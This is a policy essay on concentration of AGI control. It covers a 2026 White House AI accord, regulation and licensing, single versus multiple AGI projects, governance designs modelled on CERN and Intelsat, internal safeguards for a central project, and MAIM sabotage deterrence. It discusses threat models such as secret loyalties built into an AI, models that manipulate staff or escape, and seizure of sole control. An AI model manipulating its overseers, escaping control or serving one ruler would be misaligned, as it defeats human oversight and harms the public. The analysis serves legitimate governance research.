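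Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. When asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering at the time whether to turn it into regulation.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. A presidential task force has also ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps lead that task force.

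CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed on some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines are short by the standards of legislation, but the commitment on board committees is the weakest, and they are the only one of the four layers with authority over management.

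Little is public about who will qualify as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do it, but her question is fair.

The Accord would do little about sole control even if every company complied with it. It concerns dangerous behaviour by models, and a company could satisfy all four layers with an obedient, well-monitored AGI that it kept to itself. None of the layers measures how far ahead a company is or gives anyone else access. If the president were allied with a signatory, he would have no reason to press it to comply, and only the company's own directors and the auditor it pays would be left to enforce the Accord.

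### The case against regulation

Many people think new rules would make concentration worse. According to Baker Botts, Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for regulations that act as an anti-competitive "moat". Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors, and they are present when officials write the rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August to discuss rules for frontier models that it was keeping private, and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

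Fixed costs do favour big companies. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem by exempting small developers, as California does for its heavier duties. The objection is much stronger against a licensing system, in which nobody may train a large model without permission. A newcomer might wait a year for a licence while the companies that already had one pulled further ahead.

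Licensing also gives power to whoever grants the licences. A president could approve his ally's training runs and delay everyone else's. The supply chain designation shows how such a power might be misused. In Judge Lin's view, the government used a security power to punish a company for criticising it.

Dean Ball would rather set powerful groups against one another than rely on written rules. He accepts that a few serious risks require collective action, but he wants that action to be as narrow and modest as possible. He thinks the law should, where it can, strengthen individuals and small organisations instead of centralising power. He has a possible conflict of interest because he works for OpenAI, one of the companies that broader rules would restrain, but his argument would count against OpenAI's dominance as much as the government's.

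His approach has a weakness in a fast race. If one developer's AI improves very quickly, there may be no rival strong enough to balance it, and leaving the market alone won't create one in three months. Some rule has to apply to the leader before then. But the objection is a good reason not to put one office in charge. A duty to share models with several institutions, enforceable by a court, a state or a rival, would give a president much less to abuse than a power to license AI.

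## Is one shared AGI project safer than several rival ones?

Rules that stop one developer from getting far ahead are based on the view that several developers are better than one. Some people think the opposite and would merge the leading developers into a single project, put one government or a group of governments in charge, and build the safeguards inside the project.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis had proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), whose member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere outside the consortium, leave narrower AI alone and share the benefits. Although the Commission's program is meant to win a race and MAGIC is meant to end one, either plan, if it worked, would deliberately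 create the sole control of AGI that other people want to prevent.

### The case for a single project

Suppose five developers are within three months of each other, and the leader finds a dangerous flaw that will take six months to fix. If it stops, it drops from first place to last. A single project could stop for six months and lose nothing, provided no foreign rival was close. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adds that a government project could set one list of conditions for pausing without worrying that a less careful competitor would ignore them. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

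A merged project would also have far more hardware, since the five largest American developers together were using roughly three and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the resulting speedup could reduce racing with China, because a country with a longer lead can give up some of it to work on safety.

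A single project might also be more secure. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and a government would probably give it protection that no company can buy. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND found that without government help, developers may be unable to keep a determined state from stealing their models.

The argument from misuse is that each additional organisation holding a dangerous AI adds to the risk of catastrophe. If each had a 0.1% chance per year of letting somebody cause a catastrophe with it, the total risk would be about 0.5% a year with five organisations and 63% with 1,000. These numbers are invented, and more holders would also mean more people using AI for defence. But defenders would have to stop every kind of weapon, because an attacker needs only one that nobody can stop. A government could try to watch everyone who had such an AI, but that much surveillance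 would itself give whoever ran it enormous power.

A bolder argument is that even one person with complete power over a loyal superintelligence might rule well. Past rulers did much of their harm because they needed other people's labour, feared being overthrown and believed officials who flattered them. A ruler with a superintelligence would have none of these problems, could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing, and might have centuries in which to become wiser. Several rivals with AGIs would still fear one another, which could make them behave worse.

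The optimists' argument is a poor basis for policy, though it deserves serious consideration because nobody has ever held such secure power and history is therefore an imperfect guide. The outcome would depend on one person's character, and the struggle for that position may favour ruthless people. Comfort doesn't reliably make people kinder, and a ruler who disliked the AI's criticism could tell it to stop. If the optimists were wrong about the ruler, nobody could correct the mistake. Even someone who accepted the whole argument could still think it safer not to build superintelligence yet.

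### The case against

Forethought worries mainly that a single Western project would remove rival developers, who are best placed to object because they have the expertise to notice malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. With no rivals, someone could more easily build a secret loyalty into the AI without getting caught. The project would also have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than they would get from competing companies. And it would probably grow close to the government, because the president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

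A well-designed project could avoid some of this. It could publish its risk assessments, accept legal limits on lobbying or buying media companies, and let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought considers such measures weaker than real competition, because a company with rivals loses customers if it stops selling good products, while only a policy would require a monopoly to keep sharing. Forethought's researchers had seen no plan that would clearly stop a central project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was powerful enough.

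The supposed benefits are also less certain than they look. China might respond to an American merger by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal models, or even blockading Taiwan. Pausing a project that Congress had funded to beat China would be politically hard, even with a long lead. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the project down. A single project would also be a more tempting target for attackers, who might start earlier. If it grew larger than the separate projects would have been in total, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate.

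A single project would also make research mistakes harder to catch. If its scientists all trusted the same faulty way of aligning AI, there might be no outside team with a comparable model to find the flaw.

Another objection to a single project is that everyone else would live at the mercy of its leaders, even if those leaders were kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Ordinary people behave well partly because they depend on others who can refuse to work with them, criticise them or leave. The leaders of a project that needed nobody else would not face that pressure. The project would also attract people who wanted power. A coup plotter would have to capture only one organisation, and ambitious people would try to join it long before it had built anything.

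Overall, Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but its best guess is that a merger would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. The researchers call their paper a rough research note and have little confidence in its methods, so it is more useful as a list of considerations than as a verdict.

Part of their case is that competition can also push developers towards safety, and there is now a little evidence on this. When Dario Amodei pledged in September 2026 to embed evaluators in Anthropic, Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI. This is roughly how a race to the top should work, although OpenAI then gave its assessors far less access than an employee has.

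### Who could veto, inspect or leave

A "shared project" could mean very different things, depending on what its members are allowed to do when they disagree.

| Design | Who can veto a decision | Who can inspect | What happens when a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The president, and the legislature by withholding money | Government auditors and legislators, if the project cooperates | Allies have no membership to give up, so they can only start again alone |
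| International laboratory | A council, usually with one vote per country | Staff from every member, working on site | The host country still has the building and the chips |
| Consortium modelled on Intelsat | The largest investor, and any group big enough to outvote it | Members, as far as the agreement allows | The member can try to build a rival system |
| Several projects under common rules | A shared regulator, but only when someone breaks a rule | A joint inspectorate, and rivals who test one another's products | The country keeps its own project, and the race may restart at once |

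The usual template for an international laboratory is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each member has one vote on its council. CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. An AGI laboratory could hardly publish its results without giving away the model, so it would need far more secrecy than CERN and would be much harder for the public to check.

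A country that left a shared AGI laboratory might take a copy of the weights, whereas Spain couldn't take a particle accelerator when it left CERN in 1969. The laboratory could encrypt the weights and divide the key, so that the model would run only if several members cooperated. A departing member then couldn't use its copy alone, but the host country could still seize the chips and perhaps force the staff to help.

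Intelsat, an international consortium formed in 1964 to build a satellite network, is a more promising model for a project in which one country is far ahead. At first the American member had 61% of the votes. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5% of the votes. The United States could therefore block anything, but it could not make an important decision alone. Later rules capped each member at 40% of the votes.

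The United States accepted this partly because a worldwide network needed ground stations in other countries. An AI leader needs partners less, but still needs some. American developers depend on processors from Taiwan, lithography machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea, and those countries could ask for votes in return. They would have to ask early, since an AGI might help its owner do without them.

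The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for most of the Cold War and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The second satellite network did no harm, but a second AGI project outside the consortium would bring back the race, which is why MAGIC would have its members ban all other advanced development. The ban would reduce the risk of a race but make it more dangerous if somebody captured MAGIC, because there would be no other advanced project to turn to. It would also need the same inspections and chip controls as a treaty with a compute ceiling.

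Keeping several projects under common rules preserves independent experts and leaves every country with something if the arrangement collapses. But the rules would have to be strict enough for a developer to pause safely, and each government would have to believe that the others were enforcing them.

### Safeguards inside a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, based on interviews with experts, to make a centralised US AGI project less dangerous if one happens. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

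The most detailed proposals concern how staff would report bad news. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up a model's effective compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list agreed in advance. Urgent warnings would use something like CRITIC, the system American agencies use to alert the president to a crisis. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case to a panel.

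Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop the production line. They would do this by contacting one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the halt in writing within about an hour. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and finally from a board. The president could also order a halt.

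The project would need the board's permission to start training, to continue after the first stage of training, to use a model internally, and to give it more access to systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. Approval would require a supermajority. On a board of five with a two-thirds rule, two members could stop the project by voting no.

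Congress would give the board legal authority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing its members like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, who need Senate approval and of whom no more than three may belong to one party. She also wants an internal audit team and a separate group that only estimates risk, so that the people who have to defend a decision don't also assess its risks. The remaining features are a division that plans for foreign crises and internal power grabs, a team that develops ways to verify treaties, and limits on letting AI do the project's research.

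She accepts that nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so pauses would be likely if the board followed its own rules. This is a strength of the plan, but it would also give a president in a hurry a reason to choose a more compliant board.

These features would do more to prevent accidents than to prevent sole control. Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately excludes power concentration from her report, and she wants the board to judge technical safety rather than the government's strategic use of AI. The board could stop a model that might escape, but it might have no authority to object if the president wanted to use a perfectly obedient model against his opponents. A project meant to prevent sole control would also need a veto over how the AI is used, held by people the president can't dismiss.

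### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They propose relying instead on the threat of sabotage, which they expect rivals would carry out if one state made a bid for dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return.

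The argument starts from rivals' fear that a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might invent weapons that made their nuclear arsenals useless. No promise of good behaviour would reassure them, and they would probably act before finding out whether the fear was justified. Large data centres are hard to hide or bury, and many developers have poor security, so rivals have plenty of ways to interfere. To give the other side a chance to back down, they could begin with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, bombing data centres, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI.

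Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on preventing a rival's AI project from succeeding, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation after an attack. MAIM therefore resembles the repeated efforts to set back Iran's nuclear programme more than the Cold War standoff. It would also affect the choice between one project and several, because a merged American project with a long lead is the kind China would want to sabotage.

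The plan needs a red line, an action that everyone knows will bring sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes very late and is easy to approach in small steps. By Anthropic's ratings, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026, and it isn't obvious whether a rival should act at 50%, at 90% or only at 100%.

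Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how severe it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. States could clarify their limits through talks, and early acts of minor sabotage would also signal them. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold.

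A vague line is still much riskier if each side sees different evidence. In 1962 the United States could show the world photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but there may be nothing comparable to photograph when an AI system does research.

The other requirement is noticing in time that a rival has crossed the line. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold thinks spies would watch chips and data centres but could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Research spread over many laboratories is also hard to follow. Rivals will resist being spied on, because spying that reveals their progress can also help to steal it.

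An agency that missed a breakthrough would let its rival win, and one that mistook a new cloud service for a superintelligence project might start a war. Suppose two countries each assess the other every three months, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years is 87%. Most alarms would presumably lead to more spying rather than an attack, but Arnold fears that each side would strike early because it expected the other to.

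Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since states would be frightened and badly informed anyway, and agreed warnings, inspections and gradual steps would be better than improvising. They also say that most projections put months or years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence, but David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks the gap might be only days or weeks. Even months may not be enough time. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, by invitation, and still couldn't measure its acceleration precisely. A foreign agency might have better sources, but it would have to work without the company's help.

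Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop anyone. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues add that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its project, since it loses the project either way.

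A delay might be enough to prevent sole control, though. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage stops its work for three months, the second developer catches up. But the leader can sabotage the second developer in return, and if both lose three months, the lead is unchanged.

Strong security is one of the main arguments for a single project, but the better a government protected the project from spies and hackers, the more a frightened rival would have to rely on bombs to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that developers would have to keep their models from terrorists while leaving security weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking, missile attacks would be the only threat left.

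Hendrycks and Khoja want states to harden their projects less, and hope that deterrence will lead to inspections that make spying less necessary. MIRI finds the step from deterrence to inspections circular, because a state can't threaten a project into accepting inspectors until it can tell that the project is dangerous. MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can see more easily. That line would work better, but it would also forbid a lot of harmless AI.

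Other proposals would make the threat less necessary. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the US AI industry more resilient, to reduce the pressure to race and the risk of war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and assurances to threats of preventive war. Both approaches work only if a country can survive coming second, which Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt.

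Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would at best gain some years, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. It also restrains states through threats from other states, so it offers little to citizens whose president is trying to take control of their country with an AI that no longer needs to outpace China's.

### What the choice depends on

Whether a shared project is safer depends largely on how long a developer would have to pause to make AGI safe. If a month is enough, several companies under common rules could probably manage it. If it takes ten years, a single American project wouldn't help much, because China would catch up long before then. Only an arrangement that included China could wait that long. The case for merging Western developers is strongest when the necessary pause is longer than the leading company's lead over its rivals but shorter than America's lead over China. Based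 on figures for late 2026, that is a pause of roughly three to seven months, a narrow range to justify such a large change.

The balance between attack and defence matters just as much. GLM-5.3 could already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, but defenders can repair software within days. If the next models help amateurs make biological viruses, and vaccines still take months, the case for restricting who controls the best AI becomes much stronger. Several organisations could still share that control. Three closely guarded projects would carry a little more risk of theft than one, but far less risk that someone gains sole control by capturing a single project.

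A merger also looks less drastic if the market is moving toward a single developer anyway. If one company were about to gain a lead that no rival could close, a public project with a board, auditors and foreign partners would be better than a chief executive who answered to none of them. But there are currently several strong developers, and a merger would end the competition between them.

The hardest thing to know is whether outsiders could still say no to the project once it had AGI. To do so, they would need their own chips, a recent copy of the model and people who understood it, none of which the project could take away. A promise to share isn't enough, and no existing proposal for a national project guarantees all of this.

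For now, keeping several projects under common rules seems better than creating a single shared one, mainly because it is easier to reverse. Governments can merge the developers if the danger grows, though they would have to prepare the legal powers in advance to do it within a few months. Splitting up a single project that already has AGI might require its consent.
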